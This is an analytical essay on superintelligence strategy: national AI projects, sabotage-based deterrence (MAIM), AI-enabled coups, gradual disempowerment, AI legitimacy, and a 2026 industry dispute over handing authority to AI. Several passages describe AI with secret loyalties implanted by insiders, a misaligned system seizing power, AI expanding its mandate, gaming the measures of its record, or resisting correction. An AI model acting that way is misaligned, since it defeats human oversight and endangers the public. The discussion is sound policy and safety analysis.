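Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, went into much more detail. They run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, so the United States would have no real lead until it secured them. They added that faster American research might even help China's military before it helped America's, because Chinese spies can steal research that American agencies aren't allowed to take. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published version has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

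They wanted the government to delay China's progress and secure the American laboratories before advancing towards a superintelligence that people can control. The Department of Energy would probably own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day, so companies would do that work in a public-private partnership. Private investors would pay for capabilities and receive some of the profits, while the state would pay for security, control research and oversight. The big cloud companies alone expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

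Harris and Harris took oversight more seriously than the commission did. Major decisions would need independent approval from more than one person, an idea they borrowed from the nuclear chain of command. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. The project would also need to be able to halt if its security failed or its AI looked uncontrollable. But they left many of the hardest details open, including how many people should approve a decision and which decisions count as major.

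Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project would use too much electricity to hide. China would therefore know about it early, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. Harris and Harris accepted this and wanted offensive operations against rival projects from the first day. They also reported that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

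### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is that states might not race to build superintelligence if they expect their rivals to sabotage them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because they did not believe China would let it proceed without interfering.

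They argued that a state racing to superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everybody, or keep control of it, which would put every other state at its mercy. In both cases, rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and they could use anything from covert interference to, in the extreme, a physical attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

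The strategy's other two parts are non-proliferation and competitiveness. Non-proliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states, since threatening sabotage is unlikely to deter a group with no data centres. Competitiveness means building up a country's economy and armed forces with AI, for instance by making more chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. States would keep competing without any of them seeking dominance.

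A small calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a state values success at 10 and mutual restraint at 3, while being sabotaged costs it 2. If p is the chance that a rival detects the attempt and stops it, racing is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p

The state holds back only if this is less than 3, so p must exceed 7/12, or about 58%. More generally, p must exceed (V − R)/(V + C), where V is the value of success, R is the value of restraint, and C is the loss from sabotage. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which conditions matter.

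| Assumption | Value of holding back | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 3 | 7/12, or 58% |
| A 20% risk that the rival attacks by mistake even if the state holds back | 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 | 8/12, or 67% |
| Sabotage costs 8 instead of 2 | 3 | 7/18, or 39% |
| Success is worth 100 instead of 10 | 3 | 97/102, or 95% |

The second row shows why clear red lines matter. A state has less reason to hold back if its rival may attack it anyway, so the rival must be able to tell restraint from racing. Harsher punishment lowers the threshold, as the third row shows, but a threat to start a larger war is also harder to believe. The last row is rather discouraging because the governments that expect the most from superintelligence are the hardest to deter.

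The chance p is the product of three probabilities, that the rival notices the attempt in time, that it is willing to act, and that it succeeds. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, p is only 0.8³, or 51%, and the state races. For deterrence to work, each step would need a chance of about 84%.

### Can the threat work?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects commissioned papers on what might make such a race unstable. Several other analysts criticised mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) directly.

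Visibility is one weak point of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this difficulty as one of the first differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Satellites can spot a missile silo, and seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test. Satellites can also find a giant data centre, but they can't show whether its operators are using it to answer customers' questions or to train a system that improves itself. Better methods can also replace a great deal of hardware, as DeepSeek showed in 2024.

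In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts that there is a clear red line to watch for. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single day would justify an attack. The full automation of AI research may not provide a clear line either, because companies are already automating that research gradually.

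Mazarr also finds the threat hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that had nearly built its system might rush to finish it and use it to block the attack. Its rival would therefore have to strike early, on uncertain evidence, and each side would know the other was thinking the same way. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

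Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Harris and Harris point out that destroying a data centre may not destroy the model, because its owners can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that deterrence would slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently. In the calculation above, a project that resumes after two years loses only part of the value of success, which makes racing more attractive. Better cyber defences could make matters worse, because missiles might then be the only credible threat left. *Against racing to AGI* still supports using deterrence if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive lead, is close.

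Mazarr's deepest objection is to the nuclear comparison. During the Cold War each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead requires states to stay ready to strike first. A closer precedent might be Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects more broadly to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because it is a general-purpose technology. The institute is arguing against arms control, but its point also applies to deterrence, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve banks and hospitals.

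Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a doctrine. If so, the standoff may be unavoidable even if it is dangerous, and the practical choice is whether to make it more stable. This is a fair answer to the objection about escalation, but it does little to answer the objection that the threats are not credible, because a state will not deter anyone with a threat it cannot carry out.

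*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument into three claims that readers can judge separately. This is useful because one claim can hold while another fails. China might expect an American superintelligence to ruin it but not dare to attack, or it might attack and find that the United States retaliates instead of giving up.

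As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and harden its infrastructure so that an attacker could not expect to get away with a strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. They add that the United States should develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

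The choice between these strategies depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If capability grows gradually, sabotage risks starting a war over an advantage that may never become decisive. If a six-month lead can become overwhelming, as Bostrom feared, hardening power stations will not protect the country that comes second. Mazarr conceded that a single sharp threshold could change both governments' behaviour, though he saw little sign that either expected one.

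### What tabletop exercises can add

No country has yet tried to stop a rival's superintelligence, so some researchers use games in place of experience. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams of players represent governments and technology companies. Facilitators lead them through several simulated years of AI development, and the teams decide what to research, whether to cooperate and how to respond to crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 such games over four years.

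In the simulation games, races destabilised the world and cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity repeatedly affected who was ahead, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These results fit the worries about hair-trigger decisions, but they don't measure how likely war is. The same designers wrote the rules for all 43 games, including how quickly AI can advance, and the findings come from facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison. Players also risk nothing by ordering an attack. Games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as two officials who each think the other has authority to call off an operation. A useful way to test MAIM would be to give teams the same ambiguous intelligence but different red lines, and record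 how often they attacked a rival that was holding back.

### A national project and democratic control

A public project would give elected officials a decision that a few executives now make, which is an advantage only if those officials know what is going on. The Manhattan Project is a poor model because Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, and most members of Congress had funded it without knowing what it was. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid repeating this. Harris and Harris also hoped for public accountability, but thought the project would have to limit information about its main decisions to a small group. American voters might then know little more than that the project existed, which China would also know from its electricity use.

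The president might not need a new law to begin centralising AGI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require safety reports, might be enough. The act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defence. Courts could still intervene, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But a lawsuit takes months, and judges tend to defer to the executive on military secrets.

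Another problem with MAIM is that, if it worked, the Chinese and American governments would each have a veto over how fast the other country builds superintelligence, and voters in neither country would have agreed to this. An American president can also order covert action without a vote in Congress, after signing a written finding and notifying selected members.

The best argument for a national project is that the public can control a government's use of superintelligence better than a company's. Voters can replace a president, the Senate can question officials, and soldiers swear loyalty to a constitution, whereas an AI company's customers can only cancel their subscriptions. Aschenbrenner noted that the laboratories' special governance structures failed the first time anyone tested them, and OpenAI's board did reinstate Altman in November 2023, five days after firing him. If a company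 commanded something like a superweapon, the public would have to control it mainly through laws, which the company might by then be able to ignore.

This shows that public command is more accountable than unchecked private command, but not that a single merged project is best. Several companies can watch and compete with one another, and a government that owns none of them can regulate them all. A merger would remove those checks and make the state both developer and inspector. Officials could also use the project to seize power. A project with Senate-confirmed leaders and independent inspectors would probably improve on today's laboratories, but a secret one that reports only to the president might not.

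Reversing the decision would be possible in principle. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, after spending about $2 billion on it. But no foreign rival was racing to finish the collider first, and its work was not secret. Harris and Harris recommend "no-year" funding, which a project can keep beyond the end of the fiscal year, and acknowledge that it takes away some of Congress's power over the budget. They also plan to pay investors from the project's products, so those investors could lose money if Congress stopped the project. An annual vote to continue, based on a report from outside inspectors, would preserve more control but cause some delay.

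### What the United States has adopted

By December 2026 the United States had adopted much of the language of a race but not the central proposals. Congress had not created the commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, and the leading laboratories remained separate private companies. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argued that the country lacked a national strategy and set out six archetypal strategies to help develop one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to win the race through faster permits, more data centres and exports of American technology. Trump later rejected calls to slow down.

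The nearest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research, with companies as partners. Its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, and it does not put the frontier laboratories under government command. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

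Export controls on advanced chips resemble the non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they date from 2022 and also serve ordinary military and commercial aims. The US government has announced neither a policy of sabotaging rival superintelligence projects nor the promise of restraint that Mazarr wants. Legal limits on military AI are also incomplete. According to *AI #161 Part 2*, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also restrict autonomous weapons, but the executive branch could waive those restrictions for up to a year at a time.

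## 2025: Who would command superintelligence, and the case for democratic control

The plans for a national project mostly assumed that a government in command of superintelligence would stay answerable to its voters. In 2025 several researchers argued that governments answer to the public largely because rulers need many people to cooperate with them. If AI can do those people's work, elections and constitutions may do less to constrain rulers. This worry led to one argument about sudden seizures of power and another about a slow loss of influence. Two older arguments, about legitimacy and about correcting mistakes, hold that people should stay in charge even if an AI would govern well.

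### Seizing power without soldiers

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize a country without the human help it would need today. Such a group now depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse its orders in a way that AI systems replacing them might not.

History supports the claim that refusal matters. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the National Assembly but did not drag out the legislators, who voted within hours to end it. But refusal sometimes fails. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders carried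 out the crackdown.

Replacing people with copies of one model also changes the odds that a coup succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real commanders are not fully independent, because they watch one another before they choose. Twenty copies of the same model will probably all decide alike, so the chance is closer to 90%. But the same correlation could protect the public, because a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse them in every unit. No army of people can guarantee that, so a great deal depends on who trains the model and what they train it to obey.

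Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to a leader, for example if a president replaces officials with systems that follow the president's orders, even illegal ones. The second is secret loyalty. Company insiders could train a model to serve them and sell it to the army, and because AI helps build its successors, the loyalty could carry over from each generation to the next. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons and everyone else has weaker ones. Companies' internal use of unreleased models is already a mild form of this.

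They therefore proposed that developers and governments adopt rules against using AI for a coup and require AI systems in government to obey the law. Auditors would check AI systems for secret loyalties, and tighter security would stop a lone insider from tampering with their training. Several bodies, including those that oversee the executive, would have access to advanced AI so that nobody had a monopoly on it. The rules are the weakest of these measures because the person most likely to break them may be the one in charge of enforcing them. Audits are harder to evade, but auditors don't yet have a reliable way to find a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

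The argument depends on AI that obeys the plotters and can replace people in the jobs that matter for a coup, including physical ones such as holding a building. Today's models cannot yet replace people in these jobs on any scale. One reader replied to *AI-enabled coups* that plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure of power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. This risk gives plotters a reason to hesitate, but it also makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

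### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. States and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxes, soldiers and consent. AI will make states and markets less dependent on people, so they will serve people less well, even if no AI is hostile and each decision to use AI seems sensible at the time.

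Problems in one part of society would worsen problems in others. A company that replaces its staff with AI has a reason to spend some of the gains on lobbying and advertising for more replacement, which brings it further gains. A legislature could try to stop this, but by then the companies would have more influence over it. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also lose less revenue when its citizens stopped working. In 2024 the American government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so it currently loses a lot of money when people lose their jobs.

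Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has reached similar conclusions. He argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, and that they could lose that power while elections carry on as usual. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not the company's, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than even AI-assisted people can. Owners who insisted on supervising such a firm would only slow it down. If their competitors gave up supervision, they would have to do the same or lose the business, though none of them may want this outcome.

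*Human empowerment in an AI society* distinguishes cases where a few people gain power at everyone else's expense from cases where everyone loses, as in an endless arms race between countries. The two need different remedies, so breaking up a dominant company, for example, helps against concentrated power but might worsen a race by adding competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. But pensioners mostly neither work nor fight, and rich democracies still spend a large part of their budgets on them. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, although enslaved people had no votes and the trade made money. So votes and moral conviction also matter. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners once worked and today's workers expect to retire, which makes the two groups allies, and that a country may abandon a moral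 conviction when acting on it becomes expensive. Nobody knows how much influence people would keep if institutions no longer depended on them economically.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* challenges the argument by questioning whether civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing. If it doesn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. That would make it harder to tell how much AI contributes, but it is hardly a reason to let AI contribute more. A more hopeful objection is that citizens with capable AI advisers might notice their loss of influence and vote to stop it. They could do so as long as votes still bind the government, but votes may no longer have that power if a country waits until the loss is obvious.

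### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, published in April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared a future AI economy with those of countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with plenty of oil money needs neither a skilled workforce nor many taxpayers. It can neglect schools, buy off some opponents and pay police to deal with the rest. Drago and Laine expected AI to give governments and companies everywhere the same incentives, since data centres would bring in the money and employ few people.

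The political scientist Michael Ross found evidence for such an effect in 2001. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, and those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Some countries may rely on oil because bad government had already left them with little else to sell.

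Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s, and that the harm to democracy appears only afterwards. Their reply is good and fits Drago and Laine's argument, which is about money that reaches the people in charge. Still, the effect is at most a tendency. Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because its parliament and civil service had been strong for decades.

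The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the danger. Oil states sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, but if AI took over work everywhere, AI companies would have fewer customers with wages to spend. They would have to sell to one another, to governments or to people living on public payments. On the other hand, a ruler with oil still needs guards, who may turn on him, whereas AI could provide both the money and the guards. Norway's experience suggests that a country should strengthen its institutions before the money arrives, which Drago and Laine also recommended. They also called for technical defences against AI catastrophes, so that governments have less excuse to centralise the technology, and for AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

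### The right to govern

Even if none of this happened and a superintelligence governed more wisely than any parliament, many political philosophers would deny that it had the right to govern. They hold that power over people is legitimate only if those people can understand, judge and contest how it is used. If people could not understand a superintelligence's reasons, they could not judge or contest its decisions, so even its good decisions would be useful advice at best.

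Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, and that nobody stated the assumption because it was always true. John Rawls required governments to justify themselves with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens cannot accept reasons they are unable to follow. Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is a kind ruler who never uses it.

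Rost tests an arrangement as favourable to AI as possible. The system more or less tries to do its job, so alignment is not the problem. Its authority covers one field, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People can override it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost measures this arrangement against six requirements and illustrates each with an existing institution.

| Requirement | Existing institution | What Rost finds for a superintelligent authority |
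|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Wisconsin judges may consult secret software that scores a defendant's risk, with warnings about its limits | Citizens cannot assess its reasons, and existing theory has no answer |
| Accountability | Central bankers publish minutes, testify and can lose their posts | All the checks weaken together, though technical progress may help |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators served for at most six months | Unsolved, though technical progress may help |
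| Freedom from domination | Courts, governments and the European Parliament check the European Commission | The gap in ability itself gives the system unchecked power, and existing theory has no answer |
| Limited scope | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | The limits erode, though better institutions may help |
| Resilience | Governments added layers of financial regulation after 2008 | One system is a single point of failure, though several that check each other may help |

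The row on accountability needs some explanation. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one, so one weak check does not ruin the others. If three independent checks each have a 10% chance of failing, all three fail together only once in a thousand cases. With a superintelligence, every check depends on whether the overseers can judge its work. If they can't, all three fail at once, and the chance of that could be as high as 10%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

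How convincing this is depends on Rost's distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. Reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to read it, a problem that research may solve, and incomprehensible if they could not follow it even with full access. Rost expects the second, because a system that reasoned only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth consulting. But people can often check an answer that they could never have found. For example, a simple program can verify a proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find. No such program exists for deciding whether a tax is fair, so the ability to check answers only partly supports the case for AI government.

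The best case for government by AI is that institutions deserve obedience if they produce good results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its track record alone. Rost takes this seriously but objects that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge its record, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. The objection is strong for areas like social policy but much weaker where failure is obvious to everyone, as when a bridge falls down.

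Rost also considers whether the result was fixed in advance, since all six requirements come from theories that already favour democracy or human control. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed marks, so the test does not fail everything. This shows that the test distinguishes between institutions, but the reply will not persuade someone who thinks only results matter.

The argument also applies to human officials. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the risk software to inform a sentence but not to determine it, which works while judges can form their own view of the defendant. A minister who cannot understand the question and signs whatever the system recommends gives the public no more control than the system would on its own, so requiring a human signature is not enough.

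### Correcting mistakes

Governments make mistakes, and they make more of them in a hurry. Most can be corrected later, but a mistake with superintelligence might destroy the means of correcting it. So people should keep the power to reverse such decisions, and should demand much stronger reasons before giving it up. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of a New York Times essay, Klein imagines a red button that Americans can press. It would make China by far the greatest power in the world and make Americans richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines to do their work, but they would never get control back. Klein thinks AI enthusiasts are offering a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

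A little arithmetic shows how much reversibility is worth. Let G be the gain if handing over a decision goes well, L the loss if it goes badly, and p the chance that it goes badly. The handover is worth it on average if G(1 − p) is greater than Lp, which means that

p < G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 40, p must be below 20%. If people can notice the mistake and reverse it early, so that L is only 4, p can be as high as 71%. A handover that would be reckless elsewhere may therefore be sensible in a country that can still reverse it.

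It is difficult to preserve the ability to reverse course when a system is smarter than its overseers. Rost sees three reasons why such a system might accept correction and finds none of them satisfactory. It might want to be correctable, but that would require someone to have already solved alignment. Its designers might have built limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, but nobody has shown how to do this. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it isn't a superintelligence. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worth accepting correction.

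People might also give the power away gradually. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator of Rome in 458 BC, beat the enemy and resigned after 16 days, but four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Rost describes three ways an AI's authority could grow. Legislators might see that it does well in one field and give it another. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis, do well, and get their approval afterwards. Or the boundary of its mandate might never have been clear, because a problem in one field usually has causes in others. Each step could be lawful and even popular. Dependence on the AI makes the problem worse, since a right to switch off the system that runs the electricity grid is of little use once the engineers who could run the grid themselves have retired. A government that wants to keep the option has to keep training such engineers and rehearsing the shutdown, which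 costs money every year.

It is fair to object that delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI would have found. Good decisions can be reversed too, as Biden's safety order was when Trump revoked it. The argument therefore supports accepting some losses to keep options open, rather than doing nothing. It is much stronger against giving up the power to stop an AI system than against using the system.

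### Slow, poorly informed and open to capture

One objection to all four arguments is that democracies are too slow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello. By his account, AI went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can need several years to pass a law. Ball is less worried, and told Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", since the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government to respond. This is a reasonable defence where harms build up gradually and voters can complain about them, but it does not help much against a single harm that leaves people unable to respond.

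Legislatures can act quickly when they have to. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the banks in October 2008, 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed. Legislatures can also decide in advance, for instance by passing a rule that takes effect as soon as tests find a particular ability in a model, so that only the testing has to be fast.

Voters and legislators also know little about AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with the Taiwanese cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Ireland provides some evidence that ordinary people can do this kind of work. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge heard experts on abortion and recommended a change in the law, which two-thirds of voters approved in 2018. But about 19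 months passed between the assembly's first meeting and the referendum, which is a long time in AI. The Irish assembly also had a government to act on its advice, which a global assembly would not have.

Public control can also end up in the hands of a few companies or officials. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that some executives and investors think warnings from the largest AI companies may produce rules that protect those companies from smaller competitors. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who supports outside evaluators, warned that oversight must not become concentrated in a few companies. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that on February 27, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth imposed a formal designation on Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Supporters of democratic control can object to both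 sides of this dispute. Private companies should not set military policy, but the executive was pressing for fewer limits on a question Congress had not settled.

Ball answers the complaint about capture with James Madison's idea that ambition should check ambition. Ball argues that it would be a mistake to spread AI so widely that any malicious individual could harm millions, or to let any one company or small group dominate. This supports dividing control among legislators, courts, regulators and several companies, which is slower still. Addressing the complaint about capture therefore tends to worsen the one about speed, and vice versa.

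The hardest objection to dismiss is that some delegation to AI would save lives. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, a country that insists on human drivers is choosing more deaths. Hardly anyone in the industry denies this, but in November 2026 its leaders argued publicly over how far the argument extends.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Ball had started the discussion with a lecture at Harvard in October. He said that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines increasingly control governments and companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He added that people in the industry agreed this was inevitable, not that it was good. In November, Altman told a New York Times conference that gradually handing society's future to AI was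 a "terrible idea". On November 22, Alexandr Wang, one of the three originators of mutual assured AI malfunction and by then Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

Neither of them named a company. Three days later in Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) named Anthropic. People familiar with discussions inside the company said that some employees had come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reasoned that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Mills also cited remarks by Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". In 2024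 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research and order people around, and had suggested that they might one day distribute economic resources. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He wrote that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that even if autocrats decided faster and better, which he doubted, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguished AI "running the world" from AI doing a specific task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing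 software. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives but might have to slow down where it threatened jobs, and he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision.

He also accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In his view, they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its story and observes that the two sides may be closer than they sound. Amodei, like Altman, called a handover of government a "terrible idea".

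Both the report and the denial could be accurate, since Mills described what some employees thought and Amodei described what he thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements and the Axios framing uncharitable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, however, pointed out that he had not addressed his previous remarks or specified where the limits on self-improvement should be. It added that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut, Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. The executives involved all had money at stake, since Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading six days before the story appeared.

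The distinction between doing a task and governing is useful, but it blurs as tasks accumulate. An AI that assesses one claim for disability benefit is doing a task. If it assesses every claim, and officials adjust the rules to what it can process, it has more or less taken over disability policy. Three questions separate the cases better than the size of the task: who chose the goal, whether the people affected can contest the result, and whether someone can take the job back. A driverless car does well on all three because the passenger picks the destination, courts can hear a claim after a crash, and the city can withdraw the permit. AI that designs its own successors does badly on all three once its supervisors no longer understand the work.

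In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, John Palfrey (2026) similarly accepts that speed saves lives in medicine but wants people to decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. His case rests partly on the claim that AI only recognises patterns and so cannot judge which questions matter. Relying on this claim is risky because AI may get good at such judgements. A better reason is the legitimacy argument that people are entitled to choose their own goals even if a machine would choose well.

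Zvi's own criticism goes further and applies to every laboratory. He argues that they all know a handover is unwanted but have no stable plan for avoiding one after they build superintelligence, so their plans amount to a handover, whatever they call it. He knows of no alternative that isn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman, Wang and Amodei agreed on a goal that none of them knows how to reach.

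### Safeguards

Some protections would be worth having however that turns out. One is to require the legislature's consent before the government uses AI in certain major ways, such as commanding armed units, monitoring the whole population or replacing most of a department's staff. Germany has had a similar rule for armed military missions since a Constitutional Court ruling in 1994. The government needs the Bundestag's consent to send troops, though in an emergency it may act first if it asks for approval at once.

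What happens if legislators do nothing matters a lot. If Congress had to vote to stop a use of AI, the president could veto the measure, and 34 of the 100 senators could uphold the veto. If Congress had to vote to allow it, the president would need a majority in both houses. If that consent expired after a year or two, the government would have to persuade Congress again each time. Slotkin's bill on military AI is weaker in this respect because it allows executive waivers. But requiring consent offers no protection if the president's party votes for anything he wants, or if officials split one large programme into many small ones that don't need a vote.

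Amodei proposes accountability rules for autonomous weapons to guard against a seizure of power. The weapons, and any system that coordinates them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers rather than blindly follow whoever gives the orders. A legal review panel or the courts could hold an off switch, developers could train the systems to recognise legitimate authority, or both. Using both is better because either safeguard could fail in a coup. A trained system is most likely to be confused when rival leaders each claim to be the lawful government, and an off switch fails if the plotters arrest the judges. Generals will object that an enemy could also gain access to the switch.

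Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in police work, but allow them against foreign enemies. He thinks democracies may need them if others have them, for example in a war like Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the same drones can operate at home or abroad, so a ban on domestic use would be easier to trust if inspectors could check where the drones are and what software they run.

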